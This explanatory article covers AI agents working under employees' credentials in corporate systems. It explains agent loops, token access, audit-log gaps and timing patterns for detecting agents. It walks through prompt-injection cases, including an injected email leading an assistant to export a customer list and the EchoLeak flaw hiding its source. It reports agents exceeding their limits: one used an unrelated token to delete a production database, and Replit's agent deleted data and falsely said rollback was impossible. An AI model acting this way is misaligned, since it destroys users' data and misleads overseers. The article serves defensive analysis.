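# AI assistants inside corporate systems: the risks of acting under a user's credentials, and how to recognise their activity in the logs

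## How an AI assistant works inside a company's systems

An AI assistant, or agent, is a language model that completes a task by choosing and carrying out a series of operations with connected software tools. Unlike a plain chatbot, which only returns text, it can also read a mailbox, query a database, change a file or start a server in a cloud account. It needs a login to do any of this, and often uses that of the employee who set the task. The company's logs then record two very different users, the employee and the assistant, under one account. If someone steals the login, the thief's activity appears under that account too.

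Many large companies are already expanding their use of AI assistants. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, conducted from 4 May to 8 June 2026. Among respondents at organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. These figures exclude companies still piloting or experimenting with agents, so the share with an assistant running somewhere is higher.

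Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reports a smaller survey in which 56% of organisations had agents working with internal applications or programming interfaces, 44% with cloud infrastructure and 37% with data platforms. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, questioned 228 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. Its press release, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), discloses that Aembit paid for the survey and helped to write the questions. Aembit sells access management for AI agents, so it stands to gain if the results show problems.

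### The loop

According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a language model only outputs a structured request containing the name of a tool and some arguments. Each request is known as a tool call, and might be for a search, a file read or a database change. A separate program, which engineers call the application or the harness, carries out the operation, such as opening a mailbox, and returns the result to the model. This program usually runs on the employee's laptop or on a server.

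*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and other assistants work in much the same way. The application assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's message, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the application carries it out, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the full prompt back. The cycle stops when the model returns a message with no tool call.

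The assistant chooses each operation based on what the last one returned, so the sequence isn't set in advance. Simple questions take two or three passes through the loop, while a larger job can chain dozens of calls, according to Anthropic's guide to its software kit for building agents. Bolin writes that a single "turn" can involve hundreds of calls. He defines a turn as everything from the user's message to the final answer, whereas Anthropic defines it as one pass through the loop. The difference matters to anyone who sets a limit on turns.

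Suppose a clerk in the accounts department asks an AI assistant to find last quarter's unpaid invoices and draft reminders. There are 14 such invoices, and the assistant has tools for the accounting system, the customer database and the mail server. The session might go like this.

| Pass | What the model requests | Which system receives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One search for unpaid invoices due between July and September | Accounting system |
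| 2 | 14 lookups of customer contact details | Customer database |
| 3 | 14 searches for recent mail from those customers | Mail server |
| 4 | 14 new drafts | Mail server |
| 5 | Nothing; the model writes that 14 reminders are ready | None |

That makes 43 operations in three company systems, none of which receives the clerk's sentence. The company that hosts the model receives five requests. Each request includes everything so far, so the fifth contains the sentence, the invoice list, the contact details and any mail the searches returned.

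The same task could leave a different trail on another run, because the model might search the mail first or look up a customer twice. The application also shapes part of the pattern. In Anthropic's kit, tools that only read can run at the same time, while tools that change something run one after another, so the 14 lookups could reach the customer database almost together and the 14 drafts would arrive one at a time. When the application or the user refuses a tool call, the model receives the refusal as a result and typically tries another way or reports that it is stuck.

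Anthropic runs some tools, including web search, on its own servers. If the clerk's assistant uses Anthropic's web search to look up a customer's new address, the search happens outside the company's systems, so they have no search to log.

### How the assistant gets access

Each of the 43 operations needs proof that somebody allowed it. In most modern systems, that proof is a token, which is a string that a system accepts as proof of login and that has set permissions and a set lifetime.

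The quickest way to give an assistant access is to let it use the user's existing credentials. When a user logs in to a website, the site stores a token in the browser, so an assistant that controls the browser can work in the same session without the password. Coding assistants on a developer's machine similarly use whatever keys or other credentials the developer has configured there, according to a post on the security blog of AWS, Amazon's cloud division. Developers often give these assistants their own administrator credentials or a role that a whole team shares. A person with those rights is expected to use judgement about what to delete, but AWS advises customers to assume that an assistant could use any permission it holds, whatever its owner intended.

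With delegated access, the user lets the assistant act on their behalf with some or all of their own rights. This usually uses OAuth, a standard for issuing tokens. The clerk signs in and agrees to a list of permissions, and the login service issues a token that covers only those permissions. A token for the invoice task could let the assistant read invoices and create drafts but not send mail. OAuth is also the main way of authorising agents under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data, according to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026).

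An assistant can also have its own account. Microsoft recommends this for what it calls autonomous agents, which run in the background with no user present. A parent object, the blueprint, holds the credentials and obtains tokens for every agent that a company creates from it, while the agent's identity holds no password or key. Some systems, such as mailboxes and calendars, only work with a user account, and for those Microsoft offers a special account paired one-to-one with the agent's identity. It advises against giving an agent an ordinary employee-type account, because login rules written for people don't apply correctly to agents, the software that looks for stolen accounts works less well, and routine clean-ups of user accounts can remove the agent's access by mistake.

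When Baron asked organisations how an agent's identity usually appears when it acts, 52% named an application or workload identity, 43% a shared service account, 36% an identity dedicated to the agent and 31% a human user's identity, while 12% didn't know. The answers add up to far more than 100%, so many companies must use several of these arrangements at once, and a monitoring team can't assume it knows which one produced a given log entry.

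### What the audit log records

A system's audit log records which account did what, to which resource and when. A session consists of the entries that one login or token produces from its start to its end, and those entries in time order form the session's operation sequence. That sequence is most of the evidence available to someone outside the application.

A NIST security control named AU-3 is a common standard for what a log record should contain. According to Tarleton State University's *AU-3*, a record must establish what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people or things involved. The list does not include the reason for the event. When the only users were people, this mattered little, because an investigator could ask a clerk why she opened 14 customer records. If an assistant opened them, the clerk may not know that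 it happened.

AWS publishes a sample entry from CloudTrail, its cloud audit log, for an assistant that reads one stored file through Amazon's MCP server. The entry includes the account, role, session name, operation and the name of the server that forwarded the request, but it has no field for the prompt. CloudTrail does not record such reads unless the customer turns on logging of "data events", a setting that is easy to miss.

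The prompt is usually stored somewhere. Microsoft records who used Copilot, its office assistant, when and where they used it, and references to the files it drew on, but keeps the text of the conversation elsewhere. For agents that customers build in Copilot Studio, Microsoft puts only the identifier of the conversation thread in the audit log, and a separate product attempts to retrieve the text. Anthropic's kit writes a transcript to the disk of the machine where the assistant runs. An investigator who wants to connect the 43 entries to the clerk's sentence needs access to both the log and the conversation text, and an identifier or reliable timing that links them.

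Even with the prompt, an investigator can't fully explain an operation. The prompt would show why the model searched for unpaid invoices, but not why it looked up one customer twice. In Bolin's example from Codex, the model's reasoning comes back to the application as a short summary and an encrypted block, so the company could log only the summary. Booth and colleagues ask industry, as an open question, how agents could log "their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner". NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project's status as soliciting comments.

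In Baron's report, 32% of organisations said they could tell an agent's activity from a person's "very clearly". The Cloud Security Alliance's headline, that 68% cannot clearly distinguish the two, slightly overstates this result, because the 68% includes organisations that may be able to do it fairly well. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or to whoever started it, though only 25% agreed strongly. Some software now adds an agent label, a field that marks a request as coming from an assistant, but coverage is patchy. *Track Agentic Usage in Your Organization*, a guide to the audit log of the monitoring company Datadog, lists agents from other companies as "not tracked", so their actions look like any other use of a key or token.

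### Unusual compared with what?

When the log doesn't record a reason for an action, security teams rely on a baseline, a statistical description of what an account, or a group of similar accounts, normally does: which systems it uses, at what hours, from where and how much data it reads. Detection software compares each new session with the baseline and computes an anomaly score, which measures how far the session departs from it. If the score passes a threshold, a person investigates. If the clerk normally opens 30 invoices in a working day, a session with 43 operations in a minute will score high. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an opinion piece by a security executive at the vendor Exabeam, argues that behaviour is often better evidence of a stolen account than the credentials are, and that agents need baselines of their own. The first claim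 is plausible, since a stolen password still works. But a high score shows only that the session is unusual for that account, not what caused it.

The activity on the clerk's account has four possible causes. The most ordinary is that the clerk is doing the work herself. It is the end of the quarter, she is behind, and at nine in the evening she is rushing through overdue accounts by hand. She chose every operation and wanted the result.

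The session may also belong to an approved assistant doing its task, as the one in the table above does. The model chose the operations, and the clerk has probably not reviewed each one, but they serve her request. Software that learned its baseline from the clerk's own working habits may well rate this session as more suspicious than a careful intruder's.

A misdirected assistant is an approved assistant that does something its user did not want. One cause is prompt injection, in which someone places text in material the assistant reads, written so that the assistant treats it as an instruction. The loop makes this possible because the application adds every tool result to the same prompt that holds the user's request. For example, one of the 14 customers, or someone posing as one, might have sent an email with a line asking for the full customer list "for reconciliation". The search in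 the third pass would return that email, and the model might then request an export of the list and a message to an outside address. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its rights.

The assistant can also make mistakes with no outsider involved. AWS gives the example of an agent that is meant to clean up temporary files but mistakes production data for them and deletes it. Long sessions add another risk, because Anthropic's kit replaces older messages with a summary when the conversation nears the limit of what the model can take in. The summary may omit specific early instructions, such as "Drafts only, don't send anything".

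The remaining cause is a session takeover, in which an intruder, whether a person or a program, uses the clerk's login or token. The intruder might have tricked her into giving up her password or copied the token from her laptop. The speed of the activity is a poor way to identify a takeover, because an intruder can use an assistant too.

All four can appear in the log under the same name, with valid credentials and operations the account is allowed to perform. An injected email and a takeover are especially easy to confuse, because both can end with the customer list being sent to a stranger's address. In a takeover the stranger holds the credential, whereas in an injection the stranger has only written an email that the assistant read. Cancelling the clerk's token shuts out an intruder who has no other access, but it leaves the injected email in the mailbox, where the assistant can read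 it in the next session.

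## What can go wrong when an assistant acts with a user's credentials

An assistant that works under an employee's login can do harm in several ways, only some of which involve an attacker. In the invoice example, the attacker's injected email exploits a weakness much older than language models.

### The confused deputy

The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics and wrote them to a file in a system directory called SYSX, so Tymshare had given it permission to write anywhere in that directory.

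Tymshare kept its billing records in SYSX too. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The user did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers several fixes and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write a user's output to SYSX, but somebody might have a good reason to put it there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever Tymshare added one. The code was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. In Hardy's view, the underlying fault was that the compiler "serves two masters". It had the user's authority for the debugging output and its own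 for the statistics, but it could not specify which one it was using for a given file.

An assistant that holds the clerk's rights fits the story closely.

| At Tymshare | With the clerk's assistant |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The AI assistant |
| A user who may run the compiler but not change the bills | An outsider who may email the clerk but not open the customer database |
| The compiler's permission to write in SYSX | The clerk's rights, which the assistant uses |
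| A file name, typed where the compiler expects one | A sentence in an email that the assistant reads |
| The billing file | The customer list |
| The operating system, which checks the compiler's permission | The database and mail server, which check the clerk's |

The comparison fails because the compiler and the assistant take different kinds of input. The compiler expected a file name and treated what it received as one, so Hardy could propose a clean remedy in which the user supplies a "capability", a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. Someone with no rights to the billing file couldn't supply one for it. An assistant reads ordinary prose, and any sentence in it might work as an instruction.

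David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that prompt injection is much harder to fix than SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an input such as a web form. Programmers can stop this by marking the user's input as data, so that the database never runs it as a command. A language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and nothing in its design separates instructions from data. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" and thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection.

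In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe a flaw of that name in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used office product. Copilot could read any email or file that its user could. An attacker with no account at the company only had to send the user an email containing hidden instructions. When the user later asked Copilot an ordinary question about work, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal documents. It could then put confidential details into its answer in a form that the user's software sent to the attacker's server, without the user clicking on anything.

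The access checks passed because nobody exceeded their permissions. Mail servers accept email from strangers, and Copilot opened only files that the employee could open. The data left through a Microsoft service that the company's browsers already trusted. Microsoft had filters to catch injected instructions and outgoing links, but they inspect text rather than permissions, and the researchers who found the flaw got past both. The data leaked even though Copilot couldn't send email on its own, so it isn't safe to assume that a read-only assistant can't leak data.

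Researchers at Aim Security built a working demonstration of EchoLeak in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May, and both companies disclosed it publicly in June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in an attack. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. They are right that the product was real, but nobody is known to have lost data.

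SC Media's *After the identity fix*, a commentary by the engineer Nik Kale, describes another prompt injection flaw, in Copilot Studio, that became public in April 2026. Microsoft's patch closed one route by which data could leave, but Kale points out that it did nothing about the weakness Hardy had described 38 years earlier.

### Rights the employee never uses

EchoLeak would have worked on an employee with exactly the permissions her job required. Employees often have more permissions than they need. They change departments and keep access to their old folders, or an administrator gives them a broad role because it's quicker than working out a narrow one. Much of this extra access does no harm for years because the employee has forgotten about it or has no reason to use it.

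An assistant may well use access that its user no longer needs. Suppose a clerk worked in payroll until 2022 and nobody removed her access. She asks the assistant for everything on a customer named Marsh, and it searches every folder her login can open. It finds the salary record of an employee who is also named Marsh and copies a line from it into a draft to the customer. The clerk would never have looked in the payroll folder. ITWeb's *Can we manage the risks posed by AI agents?* warns that people may not know how much their profiles permit, whereas agents quickly find out. That is plausible, though the article offers no measurements.

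Permissions that are each well chosen can also add up to excessive access. Hartman notes in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* that one agent may hold credentials for a cloud provider, a mail system, a code repository and half a dozen other services. Each credential might be as narrow as possible, yet nobody designed the combination. The agent's needs also change with every task, from reading a database to releasing new software, so a fixed set of permissions has to be wide enough for all of them. Hartman, an instructor at the training organisation SANS, is promoting his own design for a system that would issue credentials one task at a time, but his observation doesn't depend on that design.

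The loss of a database at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, shows how much damage an unnoticed permission can do. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry dates the loss to 24 April 2026. According to the founder's account, Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (2026), a coding assistant (Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into mismatched credentials and chose to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do this, it used a token it had found in a file unrelated to the task.

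Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete the live production database that customers relied on. The assistant used the token to delete the database, and the same request removed the backups that Railway stored with it. According to Crane, this took nine seconds, which is too little time for anyone to step in.

Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the main points. The token gave access to everything in the account, "the maximum access possible". The two sides disagree about whose fault that was. Crane claims that Railway offered no way to limit a token, while Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed but that the option wasn't obvious when creating a token. Either way, the token's owner didn't know what it could do.

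Crane wrote his post about 30 hours after the deletion, when he had only a three-month-old backup. His customers had no record of the people arriving to collect cars that Saturday morning. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported, so the permanent loss was much smaller than it appeared when he wrote. The disruption was still real, and the recovery has little bearing on the problem with the permission itself. The token had been stored on disk without causing any trouble, and an ordinary script would have used only the credentials its programmer gave it.

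### Errors with no attacker

At PocketOS, the assistant made a bad decision with access it should not have had; no attacker was involved. In two other cases of the same kind of error, the person affected has given a first-hand account.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI assistant writes and runs code on request. In a post on 18 July, which The Stack reproduces, he complained that the assistant had deleted his entire database during a "code freeze", when nobody is supposed to change anything. Two days later Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and called this unacceptable. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit was using a single database for preview, testing and production at the time, so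 a mistake made during development could reach live data.

The assistant also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible because every version of the database had been destroyed. In a follow-up post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually, but the assistant was wrong in both accounts. The stakes were lower than many headlines implied. Lemkin later said that the app was a demonstration, though it held real data, and estimated that he had lost around 100 hours of work.

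The second case is more instructive because the assistant broke no instruction that its user remembers giving. Alexey Grigorev describes it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (2026). Grigorev hosts his online courses on a cloud system that he manages with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform keeps a "state file", which lists everything it manages. On the evening of 26 February 2026, Grigorev was setting up a new website from a new laptop and had left the state file on his old laptop.

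Without the file, Terraform treated his existing infrastructure as missing and began creating it again. Grigorev noticed, stopped the process and asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to delete only the duplicates. While it worked, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new laptop and pointed the assistant to it for comparison. The assistant unpacked the folder, replacing the new state file with the old one. The assistant then wrote that it would run "terraform destroy", which deletes all the infrastructure recorded in the state file, because this would be cleaner than removing the duplicates individually.

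Grigorev thought that was logical and let it go ahead. But the state file now listed the production system behind his courses. The command deleted the database, which held two and a half years of students' work, along with its automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that he couldn't see in his own account and restored it 24 hours later.

Fortune (2026) attributes the deletion to a small setup mistake on the new laptop, but Grigorev's account includes other causes. The missing file led to the duplicates, but the assistant could reach production only after it swapped the files and he didn't notice. He had also ignored the assistant's earlier advice to keep the two projects separate, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He writes that "this incident was my fault" because he had delegated commands he should have reviewed.

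These cases share a pattern with the one at PocketOS. Abdelwahab observes that an agent's interpretation of its task can drift, and that after making a mistake it tends to keep going where a person would stop and ask for help. Grigorev's assistant was cleaning up an earlier error when it deleted production, and the one at PocketOS was trying to repair a credential problem. The three incidents show that an assistant can cause serious damage while trying to finish the job its user gave it. They are too few to show how often this happens, and people rarely write about clean-ups that go well.

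Such errors are hard to spot from the type of operation alone. Grigorev wanted the assistant to delete some resources, so deletions in the log would be expected. Only the names of the deleted resources would reveal the mistake, so the monitoring software would need a list of those in production.

### When the log contains only the employee's name

In these cases everyone knew that an assistant was responsible, because the user had been working with it at the time. They might not have been able to tell from the audit log. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's interface handled the deletion at PocketOS as it would have handled a command from a person or an automated script. Crane connected the request to the assistant.

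Suppose someone exported a customer list last month through a clerk's account, and the log contains only her name. She truthfully denies doing it, but a guilty employee would deny it too. If the company disciplines her, it may be punishing her for something the assistant did on instructions in a stranger's email. If it accepts that "the assistant must have done it", any employee who steals data can use the same excuse. Without further records, neither she nor the company can prove who exported the list.

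The investigation also gets larger, because each possible cause requires different work. If an injected email was the cause, the investigator has to search other mailboxes for the same message, since colleagues' assistants may have read it too. If an intruder took over the account, the investigator has to find out how they got in. If the clerk did it herself, the matter goes to her manager or the police. An investigator who can't tell which of these happened has to pursue all three at once, and may lose days while the actual cause remains in place.

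Asking an assistant why it did something doesn't settle the question. After the deletion at PocketOS, Crane asked the assistant for its reasons, and it produced a long statement listing the rules it had broken. Crane presents this as a confession "on the record", but the model generated it after the event, in answer to a question that assumed fault, and it may or may not describe what led to the deletion. Replit's assistant was confidently wrong about something much easier to check.

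An attacker can make the activity even harder to trace. In EchoLeak, the injected email could stop Copilot from citing it as a source, so the employee would see no sign that an outsider had influenced the answer. Reddy and Gujral connect this step to AU-3, the NIST control on what a log record should contain. A record may accurately show that Copilot opened a file for an employee but omit the attacker who caused it to do so.

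The NCSC holds that people remain responsible for what an agent does. According to Security.NL's *Brits NCSC*, this responsibility covers the decision to deploy the agent, its access and safeguards, and the consequences of its use. Managers and administrators usually make most of those decisions, so the guidance gives little support for blaming an employee just because her name is in the log. The NCSC also wants companies to decide who owns the system, who approves its access and who reviews incidents before the agent handles real data. Many companies apparently haven't made these decisions. A speaker at the RSAC 2026 security conference, quoted in ITPro's *Systems are deterministic, people are probabilistic*, called "who owns this?" the hardest question to answer today.

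A separate identity for each agent, which the NCSC recommends, would help, as would an agent label, but only with activity after the company introduces them.

### One login, many operations

A second factor, such as a code from the user's phone, protects only the login. The user usually won't need to enter another code until the token expires, unless the company requires one for certain operations. All 43 operations in the clerk's invoice session could depend on a single check, which she passed before she typed her request.

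This arrangement was reasonable when the person who logged in also chose each operation, although a thief who copied a token could act without logging in. With an assistant, by design, the person who logged in no longer chooses each operation.

In EchoLeak, the attacker had no account and never had to log in. Copilot did everything under the employee's login, including what the attacker's email caused it to do, so a stronger second factor would have made no difference. At PocketOS, the assistant could act without anyone logging in, because the token on disk was long-lived and still valid.

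Shorter-lived tokens reduce the second problem but not the first. SC Media's commentary describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to summarise a PDF. Hidden instructions in the PDF lead the agent to change a customer's email address to the attacker's and then request a password reset. Every credential in the example is narrow and short-lived, and every request passes its checks. The checks establish who the agent is, what it may access and on whose behalf it is acting, but not whether the user asked for the customer's address to be changed.

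Safeguards in a website can fail in much the same way. Abdelwahab explains that someone who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same request directly got no such delay. Railway has since applied the delay to direct requests too. A company checking its own systems should look at what happens when a request bypasses the user interface, because assistants often send requests that way.

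According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC's interim advice of 20 August 2026 tells organisations to count authenticated sessions, as well as programming keys and OAuth permissions, as part of an agent's "blast radius" (the damage it could do). An inventory that lists only the keys a company has issued to agents would miss an assistant working in a browser where an employee is already logged in.

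### A new kind of insider, or old faults?

Security specialists disagree about how much of this risk is new. IT Brew's *How IT pros should think of AI security risk* calls it an open question, even after AI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026. If assistants only expose existing faults in access management, a company can repair those faults and treat assistants like any other software. If they add a risk of their own, some of it will remain after the repairs, and the company will have to monitor for it.

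The title of Cosgrove's *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it* (2026) sums up the argument that the damage comes from faults that predate assistants, and the deletions support it well. If Replit had used separate databases for development and production, the assistant's mistake would have affected only the development database. A token limited to web domains could not have deleted anything at PocketOS, and Grigorev has since switched on deletion protection, which would at least have made the deletion harder. Companies knew how to take all these precautions before they had assistants, and a careless contractor with the same access could have caused the same damage.

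This view explains inherited permissions almost completely. It also explains much of the trouble with attribution, since people who share an account have always been hard to tell apart. The same is true of the trouble with login checks, since attackers could already bypass them with stolen tokens. In the error cases, it explains the size of the damage but not the decisions that caused it.

In the IT Brew article, Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, argues that a model isn't "rogue" just because nobody can predict exactly how it will carry out a task, or because the task was badly worded or safeguards were missing. By her argument, responsibility lies with the people who built and deployed the system, which is also the NCSC's position.

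Others think that assistants should be treated more like staff. Schuett (2026), in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, stresses that agents can improvise while using legitimate credentials. ITPro reports that Dean Sysman of the security company Axonius argued at RSAC 2026 that security teams have traditionally treated machines as predictable and people as unpredictable, and that AI is both. The PocketOS case supports this view as much as the opposing one. The token's excessive permissions were a familiar kind of fault, but nobody told the assistant to delete a volume or to search unrelated files for a way to do it. A contractor might have done the same, but a conventional script would not have.

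The insider view therefore best explains why the errors happen and why an assistant might use rights that its user has ignored for years. The comparison with staff is limited, however, because an employee who steals data usually has a motive and something to lose, and an investigator can interview her. A misdirected assistant may have acted on one bad email, and its explanation afterwards is weak evidence.

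The confused deputy is the hardest of the five risks to settle. Quarkslab, a security company, insists that it is an authorisation fault rather than an AI fault, and that each tool should check what the logged-in user may see. This works when an assistant has more access than the person using it. It does little when the assistant has the same rights as the user, because the clerk is allowed to open the customer list and the check would pass. Hartman disagrees with Quarkslab, arguing that agents become confused deputies because of how they operate, not because of configuration errors. EchoLeak supports his view, since it required neither excessive permissions nor a mistake by the customer.

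Those who blame access management still have a good reply. David C recommends a simple access rule that came out of a discussion on X: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no more access than the stranger. This rule would have stopped EchoLeak, but it would also stop the clerk's assistant from looking up a customer's account after reading the customer's email, which is a large part of what she wanted it for.

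## Why an assistant's operations look unlike a person's

A clerk and her AI assistant can open the same invoices under the same login and leave very different entries in the audit log. The clerk has to read the screen, decide what to do and move her hands. The assistant has to wait for a model to compute the next request, but the application then sends it immediately. The clerk also knows where to find things in the accounting system, whereas the assistant often has to search for them first.

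The table shows two invented logs of the same small job. A customer called Harlow has three unpaid invoices, and someone has to check whether any payments have come in and then draft a reminder. The clerk does this herself in the log on the left, while in the log on the right an assistant does it by sending requests directly to the accounting system and the mail server.

| Time | The clerk | Time | The assistant |
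|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Opens Harlow's customer record | 10:02:11.0 | Lists the types of record in the accounting system |
| 09:14:31 | Opens invoice 2207 | 10:02:13.4 | Searches customers for "Harlow" |
| 09:15:10 | Opens payments for 2207 | 10:02:15.9 | Searches invoices with status "unpaid"; error, no such status |
| 09:15:52 | Opens invoice 2231 | 10:02:18.1 | Searches invoices with status "open"; three results |
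| 09:16:20 | Opens payments for 2231 | 10:02:20.6 | Opens invoice 2207 |
| 09:17:05 | Opens an email from Harlow | 10:02:20.6 | Opens invoice 2231 |
| 09:29:40 | Opens invoice 2231 again | 10:02:20.7 | Opens invoice 2258 |
| 09:30:12 | Opens invoice 2258 | 10:02:23.5 | Opens payments for 2207 |
| 09:30:38 | Opens payments for 2258 | 10:02:23.5 | Opens payments for 2231 |
| 09:32:05 | Creates a draft | 10:02:23.6 | Opens payments for 2258 |
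| 09:34:47 | Saves the draft | 10:02:26.2 | Searches mail from Harlow |
| 09:35:20 | Saves the draft again | 10:02:31.8 | Creates a draft |

The clerk took 21 minutes and the assistant took 21 seconds. The assistant's log also contains a failed search, followed two seconds later by a corrected one, and two groups of three nearly simultaneous requests. The clerk went straight to the right record, but a phone call interrupted her for 12 minutes and she had to reopen an invoice to find her place.

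### How people pace their work

In 1980 Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell proposed a way to predict how long a practised user needs for a routine computer task. Their keystroke-level model splits the task into small acts, such as pressing a key, pointing with the mouse or moving a hand between keyboard and mouse. The predicted time is the sum of the times for these acts, for mental preparation and for the computer's response. The model covers only tasks the user already knows how to do, so any time spent working out what to do next is extra.

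An assistant that sends direct requests doesn't press keys or move a pointer, so most of that total disappears. Writing also leaves a different trace, because the clerk creates a draft, types for a few minutes and saves twice, while the assistant submits the finished text in one operation.

Human activity also follows a typical pattern over hours and days. It comes in bursts, with many short gaps between actions and a few extremely long ones. In the distribution Barabási (2005) uses as an illustration in *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics*, about one gap in a hundred is at least a hundred times as long as the shortest. Barabási compared this pattern with a Poisson process, the standard model of events that happen at random but at a steady average rate. Very long gaps almost never occur in a Poisson process.

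Barabási attributes the bursts to people choosing tasks by priority, so that they do the urgent ones quickly and leave others for a long time. *Computational Human Dynamics* (2019) describes a rival account by Malmgren and colleagues, in which the bursts come mainly from outside influences "such as circadian and weekly cycles". If Malmgren and colleagues are right, the longest gaps are mostly nights and weekends, and an account's working hours hold much of the information useful for monitoring. Under Barabási's explanation, long gaps should also be common within the working day.

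The assistant's requests come in bursts, as a person's do, so burstiness alone doesn't identify a person. But the assistant's pauses are shorter. In the example, the clerk's gaps run from 26 seconds to more than 12 minutes, whereas the assistant's pauses between groups of requests all fall between 2.2 and 5.6 seconds.

### Short gaps, overlapping requests and pauses

The shortest gaps in an assistant's log occur when the model issues several calls at once. In the example, the three invoices open within a tenth of a second, faster than a person can click, because the application runs these read-only calls together.

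A person's browser can also send requests that fast. If the clerk opens a dashboard that displays 20 overdue accounts, one click may cause 20 reads in the same instant. A dashboard normally makes the same group of requests every time, while an assistant's groups change with the task, so it helps to know what each of the company's own web pages loads. The log's precision also matters, because if the accounting system records only whole seconds, the three invoices have identical times and their order may be lost. If the clocks of the mail server and the accounting system differ by a few seconds, merging the two logs could put the assistant's operations in the wrong order.

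The pauses between the groups include the time the model spends computing, the time to send the prompt and the time to get a result back from the tool. They tend to grow with the amount of text the model has to produce, so in the example the longest pause comes just before the draft. Timing also depends on the tool. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) reports that a classifier could identify which kind of tool an agent was using from the timing and size of its network traffic, without reading the content. The classifier's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms in one figure, averaged 88.9% across the kinds of behaviour.

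These pauses look like an obvious way to recognise an assistant. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) expected agents to show a "pause-think-act" rhythm, with gaps under one second during a burst of actions and over one second while the model computes. They recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated the Chrome browser through Playwright, a browser automation program. For comparison, they used recordings of more than 14,000 sessions of people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out, and 5,000 computer-generated samples of bot behaviour.

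The classifier recognised every agent session. The researchers removed features one at a time and could drop all four they had designed to capture rhythm without any loss of agent detection. The frequency of mouse movement and the variation in click length were enough. Playwright can click a button without the stream of small movements that a physical mouse produces. Even when the researchers gave the agent real people's cursor paths to replay, the classifier caught all 524 sessions.

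This result shows only that a website has an easier clue than the pauses, which may still be present. The accounting system's audit log doesn't record mouse movements, so someone monitoring it can't use that clue and may still need the pauses. The comparison with people is also narrow, because solving a CAPTCHA is very different from office work. Choudhary and colleagues attribute a figure of 180 milliseconds for human typing to the CAPTCHA recordings, but nobody typed in those recordings, so the figure shouldn't be used in a baseline.

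The timing of actions is more informative when the application stays the same. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models through one application on question-answering tasks on Wikipedia and shopping tasks on Amazon. A classifier given only the actions on the page and their timing could often identify the model, with an F1 score of up to 96% for the easiest one. The most useful features included the variation in the gaps between actions, the average gap before a click and the time before the first action. A company that replaces the model behind its assistant should therefore expect the timing to change, even if employees use the assistant in the same way.

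### Looking around, retrying and working in bulk

A clerk who has used the accounting system for years knows that it calls an unpaid invoice "open". The assistant has only the information from its model's training, which probably included nothing about this company, and whatever the application has put into the prompt. So it lists the available records, searches for the customer and reads a few results before it can do the job. These steps appear in the log as a series of broad, read-only operations at the start, often on resources the clerk hasn't listed in years.

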